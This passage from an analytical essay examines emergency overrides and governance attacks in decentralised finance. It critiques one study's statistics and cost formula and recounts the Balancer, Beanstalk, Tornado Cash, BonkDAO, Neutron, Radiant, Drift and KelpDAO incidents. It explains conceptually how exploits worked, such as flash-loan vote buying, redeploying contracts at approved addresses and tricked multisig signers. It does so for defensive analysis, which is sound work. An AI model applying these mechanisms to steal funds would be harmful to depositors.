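Other differences are harder to explain. The Legitimate Intervention Framework's *Efficiency & Success* reports a median response time of four hours for delegated bodies, while the paper reports 60 to 90 minutes. The framework's *Mechanisms of Intervention* counts 157 successful overrides, while the paper counts only 130 overrides in total, including unsuccessful ones.

According to the website's best-known claim, the "golden hour", stops within an hour of detection saved 82.5% of the money on average, and stops after more than a day saved 10.9%. But *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post announcing the dataset, gives 82.5% as the success rate for 2025 and 10.9% as the rate for 2024. The 82.5% is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports that keyholders' stops saved 38.0% on average. About half of those stops took 30 minutes or less. If that half saved 82.5% on average,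 the average for all keyholders' stops would be at least 41%, even if the slower ones saved nothing.

Speed surely helps, but the golden hour would exaggerate its effect even if the numbers were right, because people hurry when there is something left to save. If an attacker has already emptied a contract, the team may take a day to pause it, and the dataset then records a slow response that failed.

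### A small p-value

Elem and Talmon also conclude that losses follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^−α, with α about 1.33. They take this to mean that the average loss is finite but the variance is infinite, so a few enormous thefts account for most of the total.

The paper's evidence for a power law is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution and a fitted curve. The paper reports a gap of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001. A p-value that small means that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the losses followed the curve. The result therefore counts against a power law, unless the test was of some other hypothesis that the paper doesn't mention.

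A rough check also suggests that a power law fits the losses poorly. Under an exact power law, the largest fraction f of incidents accounts for f^(1 − 1/α) of the losses. The largest 50 of the 601 incidents would account for about 54%, but Elem and Talmon report that fewer than 50 account for about 80%. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the power law. If so few thefts cause most of the losses, an emergency power should be able to deal with the largest ones.

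### What a faster stop is worth

To compare emergency powers, Elem and Talmon propose a formula for the expected cost of a mechanism m:

cost(m) = C(m) + Σ P(h) × [T(m) × D(h) + B(m)]

C is the ongoing burden of having to trust whoever holds the power to order a stop, which users bear even if there is never an attack. The sum runs over kinds of attack h, each with probability P. T is the time to contain the attack, D the loss per minute, and B the harm the stop does to bystanders.

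Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that costs $0.5 million a minute. If keyholders contain it in 30 minutes, the expected loss is 0.02 × 30 × 0.5, or $0.30 million a year, compared with $0.75 million for a council that takes 75 minutes. Assuming both would do the same harm to bystanders, keyholders are the better choice only if the extra cost of trusting them instead of the council is less than $0.45 million a year.

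That extra cost is difficult to estimate. Elem and Talmon multiply the market value of the protocol's tokens by a discount rate and by (1 − s), where s is the average sentiment of posts about the intervention, from −1 to 1. A program scores each post using a list of words. If the tokens are worth $100 million and keyholders add 0.5 percentage points to the discount rate, the extra cost is $0.40 million with the score for StakeWise's rescue (0.21) and $0.60 million with the score for an Aave case (−0.20). Keyholders are the better choice in the first case and the council in the second. The choice of who should hold the power would thus depend on twenty posts in each case, and the program may score a post as negative simply because it mentions a theft.

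Elem and Talmon wrote the effect of sentiment on the cost of trust into their formula, yet they present these scores as confirmation of it. They did not test whether tokens trade at a discount when people dislike an override. They do concede that C and B are better treated as aids to thinking than as quantities a designer can measure.

The measure of harm to bystanders has a similar problem. Elem and Talmon count the harm once per stop, reasoning that a three-hour pause isn't three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. They suggest estimating it as the value of one minute's trading, scaled by how much of the system stops and how strongly the community objects. A 12-hour halt like the Cosmos Hub's would therefore count as the same harm as a one-minute halt. But the length of the stop matters a lot to a borrower who can't add collateral while prices fall.

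The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps taking money until somebody intervenes. At $0.5 million a minute, a vote that took three days would allow a loss of $2.16 billion, which is impossible if the pool holds only $50 million. Capping the loss at the size of the pool gives a more realistic picture:

| Attacker takes per minute | Loss if stopped after 30 minutes | Loss if stopped after 75 minutes | Yearly value of the faster stop |
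|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $3 million | $7.5 million | $0.09 million |
| $0.5 million | $15 million | $37.5 million | $0.45 million |
| $1 million | $30 million | $50 million | $0.40 million |
| $2 million | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |

Keyholders' extra speed is worth its drawbacks only in attacks of intermediate length, because either group can save most of the money in a slow attack and neither can save any in a very fast one. The choice between the groups therefore depends on how long real attacks last.

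### Balancer's two kinds of pools

The theft from the exchange Balancer on 3 November 2025 comes close to an experiment on this question. The second version of Balancer let the team pause its "composable stable pools" only for a fixed period, so that users would eventually have contracts free of outside control. When the attack came, that period had expired for the older version 5 pools but was still running for the version 6 pools, which had the same flaw.

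The pools held tokens that trade at nearly fixed rates, such as ether and staked ether. To compare them, the code multiplied each amount by an exchange rate and dropped any fraction. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenZeppelin, give the example of 17 units at a rate of about 1.058, for which the code returned 17 instead of 17.99. Each unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, so the error is negligible in a normal trade.

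The attacker made the rounding error matter by first reducing a pool's balances to almost nothing. Balancer let users combine many swaps and settle only at the end, so the attacker could trade pool shares without owning any. The attacker then repeated three swaps. The first set the balances to make the rounding error as large as possible, the second bought tokens too cheaply, and the third restored the balances for another round. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained 128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* reports more than 65 small swaps, all made while the attacker's contract was being deployed and so in one transaction. The attacker withdrew the proceeds in a second transaction.

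The timeline below follows *Balancer*, an account by Rekt, a website that covers cryptocurrency thefts. Only the start of the attack comes from Brener and colleagues.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:40 | The attack begins |
| 07:46 | The monitoring company Hypernative detects abnormal swaps |
| About 08:07 | The pause takes effect on the version 6 pools |
| About 08:15 | The security company PeckShield warns Balancer publicly |
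| About 08:20 | PeckShield counts $70.8 million in losses |
| 08:39 | The first copycat attack |
| About 09:45 | Berachain's validators halt their network |

Elem and Talmon describe the pause as automatic in one place and as triggered by the team in another. It came 21 minutes after the alert, faster than the typical keyholder response in their data. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that the pause protected $19.3 million and that large depositors then withdrew their money safely.

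Elem and Talmon conclude that the attack on the version 5 pools succeeded because nobody could pause them any longer. That explanation holds only for money that left after 08:07, since a team able to pause both versions would presumably have paused them together. Rekt puts the losses on Ethereum at about $91.5 million and traces the main theft there to one attack transaction and one withdrawal. PeckShield had already counted $70.8 million in losses 13 minutes after the pause, which suggests that much of the money had gone before anyone could have stopped it.

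The $19.3 million is also uncertain, because nobody knows whether thieves would have reached every version 6 pool. Some older pools survived without a pause. According to Xeonus and 0xDanko, Balancer and the security company Certora moved $4.1 million out of flawed pools that no outsider had yet attacked. Judging by the Ethereum block numbers they give, this rescue came about nine days after the first theft. Those depositors were probably lucky, because the attacker had left a contract on the chain that others could adapt by changing a few addresses, and copycats were still at work a week later. At least 27 other exchanges had copied Balancer's code, including the flaw.

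AMBCrypto divides the $45.7 million "protected or recovered" by the $121.1 million stolen and gets a mitigation rate of 38%. But the $45.7 million includes $19.3 million in paused pools that was never stolen. Only $26.4 million was recovered, or 22% of the stolen funds. That leaves $94.7 million, almost exactly the figure for the theft that Elem and Talmon cite from Balancer's own report. AMBCrypto's figure of $75.4 million still held by the attackers is therefore probably too low.

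Most of the recovery came from StakeWise destroying and reissuing its tokens. Outside rescuers returned another $3.9 million, some of it by getting their own transactions in ahead of the attackers'. Balancer had agreed beforehand to pay such rescuers 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per rescue. Sonic, one of the affected networks, froze the suspected attacker's accounts within two hours, but this was too late to save 78.5% of the funds there. The attacker had signed a permission that let a different, unfrozen account move the tokens.

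### When should a pause expire?

An earlier calculation suggested starting with an override and removing it once the code has proved reliable. Balancer's pools contained a flaw even though they seemed to have met that condition. Brener and colleagues trace it to a change made in July 2021, so it remained for more than four years while the code held large sums and its developers offered rewards for reporting bugs. Four audit firms reviewed parts of the code, though OpenZeppelin's audits did not cover the flawed pools. Rekt adds that Trail of Bits had questioned the rounding in a related kind of pool in 2021 but could not determine whether it was exploitable.

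Elem and Talmon recommend that a pause power expire only after milestones such as formal verification (a mathematical proof that code has certain properties) or a long bug bounty with no critical finding. Balancer might well have met both. In 2022 Certora proved that the pools would hold enough assets to cover their shares, but the proof did not cover rounding errors at tiny balances.

Their other suggestion, a mandate that lapses unless the community renews it, seems better suited to such a case. Voters could keep the power while the pools still held a lot of money, without having to decide whether the code was safe. But renewal can become a habit. Elem and Talmon point out that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Balancer's third version, which did not have the flaw, gives emergency powers to a committee with a limited mandate.

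### Attacks that finish in one transaction

Elem and Talmon argue that protocols exposed to flash-loan attacks need the fastest responders, meaning keyholders or delegated bodies. But a flash-loan attack is over within a single transaction, so neither a 30-minute response nor a 30-day vote can interrupt it. Many of the 601 incidents they judged open to intervention may have been flash-loan attacks, so the $9.6 billion is an upper limit on what faster responders could have saved.

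BNB Chain's 2022 halt, described earlier, kept most of the tokens stolen in a bridge exploit from leaving the chain. The study's website therefore understates what overrides can save when it puts the average for bridge exploits at 0%, on the grounds that the attacker takes everything in one transaction.

People can also protect whatever the attacker hasn't reached yet. Suppose 20 pools hold $5 million each, and the attacker empties one every four minutes, using a single transaction for each. Nobody can save the first pool. Keyholders who stop everything after 30 minutes save 12 of the 20, or $60 million, while a council that takes 75 minutes saves only one. But if the attacker can empty all 20 in the same transaction, neither group saves anything. Attackers therefore have a strong reason to combine their thefts, as Balancer's attacker partly did.

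Defenders have a little more time to stop copycats, who must understand the first attack before they can repeat it. At Balancer this took 53 minutes, and AI systems that find exploits may shorten that time. Only automatic limits, or someone who spots the attack while it is still pending, can stop the first theft.

Some protocols have tried to make emergency stops faster by requiring fewer people to approve them. In March 2024 the lending protocol Liqwid gave its core team a stop that needs only one signature, so that the team could act within 5 to 15 minutes if a price feed failed. A separate group of guardians can also pause the protocol but needs several signatures. Requiring one signature saves the time spent finding other signers, but it also lets a thief stop the market by stealing a single key.

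## When attackers take over emergency and governance powers

A thief with the key to Liqwid's one-signature stop still can't take the deposits. But many protocols let their voters or signers replace code, create tokens or pay out a treasury, so anyone who controls enough votes or signatures can steal without finding a bug. Attackers have bought or borrowed votes, stolen keys and tricked keyholders into signing.

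### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin on Ethereum and gave votes to people who deposited tokens with it. An ordinary proposal stayed open for about a week. Beanstalk also had an emergency route for repairing serious faults sooner, which let anyone carry out a proposal as soon as it was 24 hours old and had two-thirds of all votes.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's assets. A day later they borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans and deposited it, which gave them more than two-thirds of the votes. In the same transaction, they passed the proposal through the emergency route, collected the assets and repaid the loans. Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, a survey by a security company, puts the loss at roughly $182 million. The attacker kept only about $76 million, partly because Beanstalk's own tokens lost most of their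 value.

The 24-hour wait gave people time to read the proposal, but the proposal must have seemed unlikely to pass while its author had few votes. The two-thirds threshold was also a weak safeguard, because anyone could borrow that many votes for a few seconds. Beanstalk could have prevented this by counting votes from a snapshot of what people held at an earlier block, since a flash loan can't add to past holdings. Snapshots were already common in 2022, but four years later an attacker still borrowed votes for a single block at a protocol named Unicly, according to Blockaid.

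### Code that changed after the vote

In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, the mixing service discussed earlier, approved a proposal whose author then replaced its code. Each proposal was a contract whose code ran with the governance system's permissions if the proposal passed. The author claimed that this contract worked like an earlier one the voters had accepted, but it also contained a function that let the author destroy it.

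Ethereum then allowed people to destroy a contract and put another at the same address. When a contract deploys another contract in the usual way, the new address is

address = last 20 bytes of hash(d, n)

where d is the deploying contract's address and n counts how many contracts it has deployed. The new contract's code does not enter into the formula. The attacker destroyed both the proposal and the contract that had deployed it, then recreated the deploying contract at its old address, which reset n. Its next deployment therefore received the address that the voters had approved, but contained different code.

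The new code gave 10,000 votes to each of 120 accounts, a total of 1.2 million against roughly 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker could pass any proposal. The attacker sold some of the project's governance tokens and then, unexpectedly, proposed returning control to the community, which regained it within days. Deposits in the main mixing pools were safe because no vote could change those contracts.

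More time to read the proposal would not have exposed the harmful code, because the attacker had not yet deployed it. The governance system could instead have stored a hash of the code when voting began and run only code that matched it. Ethereum blocked this method in March 2024, when it stopped letting people erase contracts deployed in an earlier transaction.

### When buying votes pays

An attacker who has to buy votes will compare their cost with what they can steal. Let V be the value that a successful vote controls and k the share the attacker manages to keep. The votes cost C, the attacker can later resell them for R, and F covers fees and interest. The attack is profitable if

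kV > C − R + F

C − R was close to zero for Beanstalk's attacker, because the attacker repaid the flash loans at the end of the transaction. The theft from BonkDAO in July 2026 is a better example of an ordinary purchase. BonkDAO controls the treasury of BONK, a joke token on the Solana network.

A BONK governance proposal needed votes worth about 1% of all BONK to pass. Halborn, a security company, reports that the attacker bought that much on the exchanges Bybit and Binance for about $4.4 million. The proposal, submitted on 30 June, was described as a reward for people who voted yes. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* points out that it listed only two actions, one of which openly sent 4.4 trillion BONK to an outside address. The proposal was public for a week, and six voters besides the attacker took part. The tokens, worth about $20 million, left the treasury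 as soon as voting ended on 6 July.

The attacker voted with 882 billion BONK and took about five tokens from the treasury for each one used to vote. This ratio doesn't depend on the price of BONK. If a treasury holds a share t of a token's supply and a proposal needs a share q to pass, an attacker who faces no opposition gets t/q tokens for each token they vote with. Here t was about 5% and q about 1%. If the proposal had needed 5% to pass, the votes would have cost roughly as much as the treasury was worth, or more, since buying that many tokens would have raised the price.

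However, the attacker can sell the voting tokens afterwards, and Protos reports that this was happening. If the tokens sold for 80% of their purchase price, the votes cost only $0.88 million net, so a 5% requirement might still have left a profit. It would also have made it hard for BonkDAO to pass anything, since only six people voted. Hypernative (2026), another security company, argues that a requirement set as a share of supply is a real barrier only when turnout is high.

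The attack's cost is somewhat uncertain. Protos cites the tracing company Chainalysis, which followed a wallet that acquired $8 million worth of tokens, some of them borrowed. On that figure, the attacker took about $2.50 for every dollar's worth of tokens, but would have paid only interest on the borrowed ones.

Some people doubted that this was an attack. An adviser to another cryptocurrency project asked whether it wasn't "just a functioning DAO", and most of the money went to a multisig that appeared to belong to a new "BONK 2.0 DAO". BonkDAO called the proposal malicious, according to The Defiant's *BonkDAO Treasury Drained of $20M via Malicious Proposal*, and notified the police, according to QuillAudits. The dispute matters for veto design because the veto holder would have had to settle it before the vote took effect.

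### Neutron and the "AI Agent Takeover"

Neutron, a network in the Cosmos family, had entered maintenance mode earlier in 2026, and its governance token, NTRN, had become almost worthless. Applications on the network, including Astroport (an exchange) and Drop (which issues tokens for staked deposits), still held millions of dollars.

In September somebody submitted a proposal titled "AIATO: AI Agent Takeover". Antipov (2026) explains in *Купить власть за $20000 и украсть миллионы. Крипторынок накрыла серия атак* that it looked like an experiment with AI in governance but contained 11 commands to replace the administrators of Astroport's and Drop's contracts. The applications had their own multisig, but Neutron's governance had higher authority.

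About an hour before the vote closed, the attacker uploaded a contract with a function named "withdraw_all". With roughly 11 minutes left, the attacker bought 31.62 million NTRN for $20,199 and staked it to get the votes. After the proposal passed, the attacker switched ten contracts to the harmful code and emptied them. The active phase lasted about 24 minutes.

In their accounts of the theft, Antipov, Protos and others do not report that an AI agent took part. A person with a script could have uploaded the code, bought the tokens and cast the vote. The title seems to have been a disguise, like the offer of rewards at BonkDAO.

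The security company GoPlus, whose figures Antipov cites, valued all the staked NTRN at about $113,000 and the assets those tokens controlled at about $9.4 million. The attacker's purchase cost about 18% of the staked tokens' value, so it probably wasn't a majority of them. Either few other people voted or the attacker already had more votes. Raising the quorum could hardly have protected Neutron, because even if the attacker had needed to buy as many tokens as everyone had staked, at twice the price, the assets would have been worth about 40 times the cost.

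Protos puts the initial loss at $9.5 million, but the attacker kept much less. Neutron's halt trapped about $5 million. Validators of the Cosmos Hub then halted their chain too, which trapped another 1.2 million ATOM, worth over $2.2 million. A further payment of more than $300,000 was still pending on THORChain, which was due to refund it. About $1.8 million had already reached Ethereum.

The halts reduced k in the formula from 1 to about 0.19. This helped the victims a good deal, but the attack still earned about 89 times what the votes had cost, so a halt like this may not discourage the next attacker much.

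The Hub's halt lasted 24 hours and 48 minutes, according to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026). For $2.2 million, it stopped everyone on the Hub for about twice as long as the halt over the secret flaw that November. The trapped ATOM went to a multisig run by companies that operate validators. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* gives the amount moved as 1.73 million ATOM. That is probably an error, since Antipov's exact figure of 1,227,121 fits the dollar value better.

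Whale Alert also calls the Neutron proposal "expedited". On Cosmos networks, an expedited proposal closes sooner than an ordinary one but usually needs a larger majority. Beanstalk's emergency route also combined a shorter period with a larger majority. In both cases, votes were so cheap that the larger majority gave little protection, and the shorter period left other people less time to respond.

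### Why the ratios differ so much

Blockaid counted at least seven governance takeovers between 9 June and 6 August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million, of which BonkDAO accounts for about $20 million. Most of the others were small, but they show how little votes can cost. The table compares the cost of the votes in several attacks, before subtracting any proceeds from reselling them.

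| Case | Cost of votes | Value taken or at risk | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million taken | $4.50 |
| Neutron, counting only what the attacker kept | $20,199 | $1.8 million | $89 |
| Neutron, counting everything drained | $20,199 | $9.5 million | $470 |
| Moonwell | $1,808 | Over $1 million at risk | Over $550 |
| BarnBridge | About $600 | $777,000 taken | About $1,300 |

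BonkDAO's treasury held its own token, so the cost of the votes and the value of the treasury rose and fell together. Neutron's voters controlled other people's assets, which kept their value while NTRN's price collapsed. A protocol can therefore become more dangerous as people lose interest in it, because its token gets cheaper and fewer people vote, while depositors who have forgotten about it may leave their money there.

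V can include money in users' own wallets, as the BarnBridge attack showed. Years earlier, users had given BarnBridge's contracts permission to take USDC from their wallets. Contracts normally need this permission to accept a deposit, and many users never revoked it. According to Blockaid, the attacker passed a seemingly routine upgrade, took over one of the contracts and used the old permissions to take USDC from about 50 wallets. The victims may have believed they had left BarnBridge long before. A guaranteed exit does not protect them unless they also revoke the permissions.

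The power to create tokens can be just as valuable. Token of Power, a small governance token on Ethereum, had a total supply of 16,384. An attacker bought just over half, then proposed, approved and carried out the creation of 10 billion more in a single transaction. Blockaid reports that the attacker sold the new tokens into an exchange pool for about $1.59 million in ether. People who had put ether into that pool bore the loss, whether or not they had ever voted.

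Attackers chose all of these cases, so they don't show how common such ratios are. But a project can estimate its own ratio by adding up the value of everything a single vote can reach and comparing the total with the price of enough votes to win. Attackers can make the same estimate, since most of the figures are public.

### Radiant's three signatures

Attackers can target the members of a multisig, even though control of it can't be bought on a market. Radiant, a lending protocol, let any 3 of its 11 keyholders approve changes to its contracts. In October 2024, attackers used malware on several developers' computers. The screens showed an ordinary transaction, while the developers' hardware wallets received a different one to sign. The software then displayed an error message. Such errors were common, so the developers tried again, and the attackers collected the signatures they needed.

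The attackers used three valid signatures to take control of the lending contracts, replace the code and steal about $50 million. No timelock applied to the change of control. The signers had not colluded with anyone. They had each followed the usual procedure and been deceived, and Bybit's signers fell for a similar deception four months later.

Whether 11 keyholders are safer than 5 depends on how many must sign. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving each keyholder, independently of the others.

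| Signatures needed | Chance that the attacker obtains enough |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 11 | 1.5% |
| 6 of 11 | 0.0006% |

Expanding the group from 5 signers to 11 while still requiring only three signatures makes theft about 13 times as likely, because the attacker has more people to try. The extra members also make it easier to find three signers quickly in an emergency, so Radiant had in effect chosen availability over resistance to theft.

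The 0.0006% is almost certainly far too low, because an attacker who has deceived one keyholder knows better how to deceive the next.

### Drift's security council

Drift, a derivatives exchange on Solana, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), an article by the law firm Travers Smith, attributes the loss to compromised administrative rights rather than a classic smart contract flaw. Drift's security council held those rights, and two of five signatures were enough to use them.

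Drift said that the attackers had obtained council members' signatures in advance, probably by misrepresenting what the members were approving. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a minute or two, but a "durable nonce" keeps it valid until somebody uses it. This feature gives people who keep their keys offline time to sign. The attackers used it to hold approvals for days. After Drift replaced its council in late March, the attackers obtained fresh signatures under the new arrangement.

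Changes approved by the council took effect without delay, so the attackers had administrative control within seconds of submitting the signed transactions. They approved a worthless token as collateral, raised the withdrawal limits that could have slowed an outsider, and borrowed real assets against the token.

The council's only mistake was signing messages its members misunderstood. It had not been slow to respond to an emergency or too eager to declare one. The power to act immediately let honest members move without waiting for objections, but it also let a thief do so. A delay of even a day would have made the change of control public before it took effect, and the real council could have cancelled it if Drift had given it a way to do so.

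### What each defence would have stopped

Attackers have exploited different weaknesses, so no single defence covers all these cases.

| Defence | Attack it would probably have stopped | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of votes from before the proposal | Beanstalk, and Neutron's purchase as it was made | An attacker with enough money can buy earlier and wait |
| Higher quorum | BonkDAO, if high enough | Honest proposals may fail too |
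| Check that the code is what people voted on | Tornado Cash | It doesn't help if voters misread the original code |
| Delay after a vote, with a veto | BonkDAO and Neutron | Somebody must notice in time and judge correctly |
| Delay after signers approve a change | Radiant and Drift | Urgent repairs have to wait as well |
| Signers who can pause but not move funds or change code | Radiant and Drift | Somebody else has to make the repairs |

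A snapshot would have forced Neutron's attacker to buy tokens before submitting the proposal and hold them while others could see the purchase. The tokens cost $20,199, so this was not much of a risk. Snapshots work very well against flash loans but add only a little risk for an attacker who buys tokens.

A delay helps depositors by giving them time to withdraw their money. Money in a treasury can't be protected this way, so a delay would have helped BonkDAO only if someone could have cancelled the transfer. The week of voting had already given everyone time to read the proposal. QuillAudits suggests that governance websites automatically attach a warning to any proposal that transfers money from the treasury. This would take little work and would probably have helped, since the problem was obvious from the proposal's second action.

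An attack on Moonwell, a lending protocol, shows why a veto can be useful even when people notice an attack. *The $1,808 Governance Heist*, by the pseudonymous ohmygod, recounts that on 25 March 2026 an attacker bought 40 million MFAM, one of Moonwell's governance tokens, for $1,808. Within hours, the attacker proposed a "Managerial Transfer" that would have given them control of seven lending markets. Moonwell also had a "break glass guardian", a multisig that could take control back from governance in an emergency. The attacker came close but did not get the money.

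Without such a guardian, holders who object to a proposal have to outvote the attacker. They may have to buy tokens, and each of them gains little, whereas the attacker would get all the proceeds. A guardian can act without buying tokens. Hypernative describes another failed attempt in 2026, against hyUSD, a token on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for over a year. The proposal would have switched two core contracts to code with unpublished source, and nobody had discussed it on the forum.

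A veto has to be very reliable when votes are cheap. Suppose there is a chance d that somebody cancels a malicious proposal in time. An attacker who is indifferent to risk is deterred only if

(1 − d) × kV < C − R + F

If BonkDAO's attacker could not have resold any tokens, a 78% chance of a veto would have been enough to make the attack unprofitable. If the attacker could have resold them for 80% of the purchase price, the required chance would have been about 96%. At Neutron, without any halts, it would have been 99.8%. An attacker who loses $20,000 can try again elsewhere, so raising the cost of votes and adding a veto work better together than separately.

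Reducing V was probably the better remedy for a network like Neutron, where the votes had become nearly worthless. Before entering maintenance mode, its developers could have removed the vote's power over the applications' contracts, or at least given the applications' own multisig a veto. Astroport and Drop would then have lost a way to repair their contracts if the multisig's members disappeared, but that seems a smaller danger than leaving $9.4 million under the control of tokens worth $113,000.

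Blockaid's preferred defence is an independent signer that simulates each transaction and refuses to approve a harmful one. Blockaid has a commercial interest in this defence because it sells such a service, but the idea suits Radiant and Drift well. Signers there were misled by their screens or by the people talking to them, and an independent signer would have examined the message they were signing. It is less clear how this would have helped at BonkDAO or Neutron, where the network carried out a successful vote directly, without needing a multisig to sign.

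Restricting what signers can do is simpler. If Radiant's and Drift's emergency signers had only been able to pause, attackers with the stolen signatures could have halted both protocols but not drained them. Code changes could have gone through a timelock instead. The same separation works for vetoes. Aave's and Compound's guardians can cancel a proposal but can't pass one, so an attacker who gains control of them can't directly steal money.

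Such an attacker could still keep a market closed and demand a ransom, bet on the price falling before closing it, or cancel every proposal to replace them. Lido's pauses expire after 11 days, which limits how much a ransom is worth. Compound's guardian can cancel proposals, but token holders have to renew that power periodically. If an attacker captured the guardian, token holders would regain control of their proposals by letting the power lapse.

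## Freezing stolen funds, and whether the power stays limited to theft

A guardian who can only pause a protocol cannot recover money already stolen from it. Someone has to freeze the stolen tokens or move them out of the thief's account. But whoever can do this to a thief can usually do it to anyone else, and courts, creditors and governments may want that power used for purposes other than repaying victims.

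### Why stolen money crosses bridges

Bridges are attractive targets because they hold many users' assets in one place and release them when a few signers or verifiers approve a message. Thieves who steal from other protocols also use bridges to escape people who could stop them. Suppose Mallory steals $10 million in USDC on a small network. Circle can block the tokens, and the network's validators can refuse her transactions. So she exchanges the USDC for ether, takes the ether across a bridge to Ethereum and swaps it there for bitcoin. No company issues ether or bitcoin, and neither Ethereum nor Bitcoin has a committee that can take them away from her.

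| Who can act | What they can stop | What escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge operator | Transfers over that bridge | Money that leaves by another route |
| Token issuer | Its own token | Anything the thief has already exchanged for another token |
| Validators | Any account on their chain | Money that has left the chain |
| Security council of a rollup | Any account on the rollup | Money that has left the rollup |

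Mallory may need only a few minutes to exchange the stolen funds and move them across a bridge. By the time Sui's validators froze $162 million of the funds stolen in May 2025, the thief had moved most of the other $58 million to Ethereum.

A freeze spares bystanders the disruption of a halt, and it doesn't seem to save less money. In the 52 cases that Elem and Talmon studied closely, stops limited to certain accounts or one feature saved an average of 43.5% of the money at risk, compared with 40.4% for stops of a whole protocol or network. The medians were only 25.8% and 10.0%, so a typical stop saved rather little, and a few very successful ones raised the averages. The difference between the averages is too small to show that narrow stops work better.

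### Ronin and KelpDAO

Ronin is a network built for the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals from its bridge needed signatures from five of nine validators, and in March 2022 attackers obtained five keys and took $625 million in ether and USDC. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. By then the thieves had exchanged the USDC for ether, which Circle couldn't freeze, and later freezes caught only part of the money. A solvency check like THORChain's would probably have revealed the theft within minutes.

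People noticed the KelpDAO theft much sooner. KelpDAO takes deposits of ether, stakes them and issues a token called rsETH in return. Its bridge relied on LayerZero, a system for sending messages between chains, and accepted a message once a single verifier had approved it. On 18 April 2026 attackers got that verifier to approve a false message, and the bridge gave them 116,500 unbacked rsETH, worth about $292 million. LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for using only one verifier, and KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting.

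The attackers had about 18% of all rsETH, too much to sell quickly at a good price. According to Travers Smith, they instead deposited it as collateral on Aave and other lending protocols and borrowed about $236 million in ether. The protocols' depositors were left with rsETH that might be worth very little. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reports that depositors rushed to withdraw and Aave lost more than $8 billion in deposits within two days.

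Part of the borrowed ether, 30,766 ETH worth about $71 million, was still on the rollup Arbitrum One more than two days later. Arbitrum's Security Council then moved it to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it.

Accounts of the freeze give different dates. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) puts it at 11:26 pm Eastern Time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared about 23 hours earlier, at 12:26 am that day. The freeze must have happened at 11:26 pm on 20 April, which was 03:26 on 21 April in UTC. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* also gives the date as 20 April.

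### A transfer in the thief's name

The council could move the ether without the thief's private key because Arbitrum accepts some unsigned messages from Ethereum. A contract on Ethereum, the Inbox, normally records who sent such a message, and Arbitrum's nodes rely on that record.

Nine of the council's 12 members approved a single Ethereum transaction with three steps:

1. It replaced the Inbox's code with a version that let the caller name any account as the sender.
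2. It sent a message in the thief's name, transferring the ether to the new address.
3. It restored the old code.

Arbitrum's nodes carried out the transfer as if the thief had ordered it. They didn't have to install new software, and the chain didn't stop or split. Nine signatures were enough, whereas Ethereum's DAO fork had needed most miners to adopt a new version of the software.

The council used the method again on 30 October 2026, a day after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. It took 8,425 ETH and about 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, puts the total at $30 million, less than half a percent of what Binance lost.

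Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news report, reports that the forced transfers used up the account's next transaction numbers, which invalidated anything the thief had signed in advance with those numbers. It adds that contract code the thief had attached to the account did not prevent the transfers. The Inbox's code was the same afterwards as before, although Ethereum's logs record both changes to it.

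The council had previously used its emergency powers to repair faults. In October 2025, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), it fixed a bug about two hours after the foundation reported it. Such a repair changes the rules for everyone, whereas in the two seizures the council took property from chosen accounts. It can do both because it can replace a contract's code, and the new code can include almost any exception.

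### Who gets the ether?

The frozen ether was supposed to help repay the victims. Aave, KelpDAO and others had formed a relief effort called DeFi United, which planned to restore the backing of rsETH. Aave Labs and its partners asked Arbitrum's token holders to release the ether for this purpose. In a non-binding vote, holders of 182.2 million ARB supported the release. This was nearly 91% of the votes, according to MEXC, but less than 2% of all ARB.

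On 1 May, 11 days after the freeze, lawyers for families with unpaid judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, the organisation of Arbitrum's token holders. Unchained puts the families' claims at more than $877 million before interest. Investigators had linked the theft to North Korea's hackers, so the lawyers argued that the frozen ether belonged to North Korea and could be used to pay the judgments.

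Aave LLC, a company that develops software for Aave, asked a federal court in New York to lift the notice. According to yyctrader's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*, the company argued that a thief does not become the owner of stolen property, so the thief's creditors have no claim to it. The company also called the evidence about North Korea "internet-post hearsay opinions", and wanted the families to post a bond of at least $300 million if the notice stayed in force.

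If police recover Alice's stolen bicycle, the thief's creditors can't have it. The ether is a somewhat harder case because the attackers borrowed it, and a borrower normally owns the money he borrows. But they got the loan by fraud, and it would be hard to justify making Aave's depositors pay for North Korea's earlier crimes.

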